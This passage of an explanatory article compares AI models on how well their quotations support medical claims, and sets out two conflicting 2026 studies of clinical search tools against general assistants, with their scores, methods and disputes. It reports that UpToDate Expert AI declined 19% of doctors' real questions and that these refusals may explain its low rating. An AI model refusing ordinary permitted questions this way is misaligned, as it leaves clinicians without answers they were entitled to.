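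| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for almost every claim, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. Nearly all the rest were partly supported. For three quarters of the claims without full support, the sections the model had read contained the missing evidence, so it had mostly quoted too little rather than invented anything. Longer claims were harder to support fully, but the researchers found that length explained only part of the gap.

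The smallest models failed earlier in the process. GPT-4.1 mini gave no citation for half of its claims, and almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the source.

Some models rank almost opposite to where Onweller and colleagues placed them. GPT-5 mini was the worst commercial model when it had to cite web pages in long reports, but the best of 14 when it had to quote from a few guideline sections. Haiku fell from second place to twelfth. Finding and tracking dozens of web pages is a different skill from copying the right sentence out of supplied text, so a model's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

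The rule for matching citations to sentences differs too. Here a quotation covers only the nearest claim before it, so earlier sentences in the same passage count as having no source. Onweller and colleagues would have assigned the citation to those earlier sentences as well and then tested it.

### General assistants and clinical products

Two studies in June 2026 compared medical search products with general models and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, published in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which many doctors use to look up evidence, against three general models. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise.

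| System | Exam questions (MedQA) | HealthBench | Doctors' real questions, rated 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two columns cover 500 questions each. HealthBench grades open-ended answers against criteria that physicians wrote. For the last column, twelve physicians rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. The raters did not know which system had written each answer.

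UpToDate declined to answer 19% of those 100 questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest rating, the answers it did give would average about 3.7, close to Gemini's average. Its low score may therefore be due more to refusals than to poor answers. The physicians found no significant differences in safety between the systems.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers added the doctors' questions because peer reviewers had objected that general models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. In the dispute that followed the study, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed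 their interests as required. UpToDate objected that outsiders could not reproduce the test on doctors' questions because the researchers had published only a sample of them.

In the other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. The main measure is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

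The questions in this study came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey and paid the physicians, although outside researchers did the analysis. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. Answer length also mattered, since every system did well on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence was also ahead among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin.

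The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench. On those questions, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 in the NYU study, while Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence to the general models, with a score of +14.1 on accuracy. The NYU researchers used a panel of three AI models as graders, which may explain some of the disagreement. But when Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat their physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed on which system was best and disagreed on the order of the others. The studies also differed in their model versions, their choice of questions, and whether they scored answers by fixed criteria or by comparing two answers.

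Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 differ in the underlying model, the documents they search, their instructions, the length of their answers and how readily they decline to answer. Feng and colleagues also turned on web search for the general models, so their study compares one search system with others. The NYU researchers say they cannot explain the results because the products' designs are closed. Measuring what a collection of medical documents adds would require running the same model with and without it, as the researchers who used the German guideline on oral cancer did.

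### How readers judge sources they do not open

Feng and colleagues found the largest difference in source quality, where OpenEvidence scored +38.8. The physicians who gave these ratings saw the text of the answers without citations, so they were rating how well sourced an answer seemed, though the text could still name a guideline. They took a median of about two minutes to submit a comparison, which leaves little time to read two answers and look anything up. A smaller group also saw the citations, and its ratings followed much the same pattern.

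Physicians agreed least about which answer was easier to verify. Kappa was 0.09 for this question, barely above chance, and 0.23 to 0.38 for the others. It may be hard to judge how easy an answer is to verify without trying to verify it.

*Verifiable by Construction* cites earlier research in which readers often took the presence of a citation as proof. If so, the high rates of working links and relevant pages in Onweller and colleagues' table would increase readers' trust even in sentences that the pages don't support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that checking is extra work for readers who already have a convenient answer, and that many lack the time, database access or medical knowledge to do it. Complete quotations reduce this work, but a careful reader of Claude Opus 5's answers would still have to go back to the guideline for more than six claims in ten.
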